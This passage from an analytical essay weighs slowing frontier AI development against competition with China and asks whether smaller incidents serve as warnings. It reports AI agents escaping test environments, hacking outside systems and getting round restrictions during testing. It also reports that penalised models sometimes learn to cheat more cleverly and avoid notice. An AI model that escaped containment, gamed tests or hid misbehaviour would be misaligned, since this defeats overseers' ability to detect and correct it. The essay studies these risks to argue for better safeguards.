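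Much of this advice is good whether or not they are right about the speed of change. In the regulator's example, resilience raises w, the chance of withdrawing a technology before it does harm, and few people who want to slow AI development would object to that. The approach is also better suited than a pause of a few months to harms that appear only with wide use, such as effects on schools or employment.

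The Hugging Face breach fits their account in part. The victim detected the attack, told the public within days and recovered. But the agents caused the harm during a test, before any customer had adopted the model involved in most of the attack, so slow adoption offered no protection. The agents did much of the work within 13 hours. If Amodei's forecast is correct, the important delay is between training a model and losing control of it, which could be far shorter than the time a hospital or bank takes to change its software.

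OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers have equally powerful tools. Slowing the most capable models could lengthen that period, but the delay might gain nothing if defenders also lost access to good tools.

### The fear of falling behind

President Donald Trump, speaking about China, rejected calls for the United States to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. He treats losing the lead as the irreversible harm and assumes that the United States can deal with the dangers of AI as they appear. That would work only if warnings came early enough for a country still developing AI at full speed to act on them.

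Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, but stressed that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping. In September he told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other developers, though some might refuse, as reported in The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

How long the United States can delay without falling behind China depends on its lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would use up the lead in two to six generations. This is a serious objection to a unilateral American law that remained in force for years, but a much weaker one to a single delay of a few weeks.

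The calculation assumes that only the delays change the American lead. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, while also negotiating with China on safety. The lead would also shrink more slowly during a delay if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, because they would have less to copy.

A lead is also worth less if the leader cannot control what it builds. In the waiting model, r is the probability that delay leads to a different catastrophe. Trump argues that r is large because a hostile power might gain control of advanced AI. But if the leading model escapes control, winning the race does not prevent the catastrophe. Someone who wants to go faster for safety's sake therefore has to show that the risk from a rival is greater than the risk from haste, and Trump's slogan includes no such comparison.

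American companies are also competing with each other. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's delay cannot give the world six more weeks if another company reaches the same point first.

### Will smaller incidents serve as warnings?

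The case for waiting for more evidence often depends on AI causing small accidents before large ones, and recent events give this some support. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times over three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Several near misses like these give more warning of a larger harm than we might get from a mirror bacterium.

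People disagree about what the incidents mean. OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete their cybersecurity tests, which suggests that the main faults were poor containment and flawed training. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempt to seize power would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

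Both accounts can be true, because an agent pursuing a test score can do serious damage without wanting power. But they lead to different predictions. If the fault is mainly in containment, better barriers should make incidents rarer and less serious. If it comes from what models learn in training, stronger barriers might hide the problem until a more capable model gets past them.

Fixing visible faults can also remove the warnings. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Fewer reported incidents could then mean that models were safer or that they were better at avoiding notice. Incidents would be most useful as warnings if developers kept some tests out of training, so that models could not learn to pass them.

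Even a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose six more generations of AI come before one that could cause a catastrophe, and each of the six has a 50% chance of producing a visible incident. The chance of no incident is less than 2%. But if each incident has only a 20% chance of leading to an adequate response, the chance of getting no adequate response across all six generations is about 53%. Raising that 20% to 80% would cut the chance to about 5%. The example treats the generations as independent, which is optimistic, because a company that ignores one warning is probably more likely to ignore the next.

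Responses to warning signs in 2026 were mixed. OpenAI did not act effectively on the signs in May and June, but it responded to the September escape within minutes. The July breach, which an employee called a "rare gift of a warning shot", helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the main AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow development. The American government set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and backed independent evaluators in an accord with leading companies, but the president still opposed slowing down.

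So far, only a break-in at another company has produced a strong reaction. Learning from incidents this way is acceptable if the next one is only somewhat worse than the last. But if capabilities double between incidents, or the next group of agents is better at hiding, the first event serious enough to persuade everyone might also be irreversible.

In 1976 American officials had no agreed trigger for moving from making a vaccine to using it, and AI developers have no shared trigger for pausing their work. OpenAI has a useful internal one, which requires staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An industry-wide version could, for example, require every developer to suspend similar tests after any model attacked an outside system, until independent evaluators had found the cause. Developers would need to agree on it before the next incident, because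 afterwards the company responsible would have a strong interest in arguing that the incident was minor.
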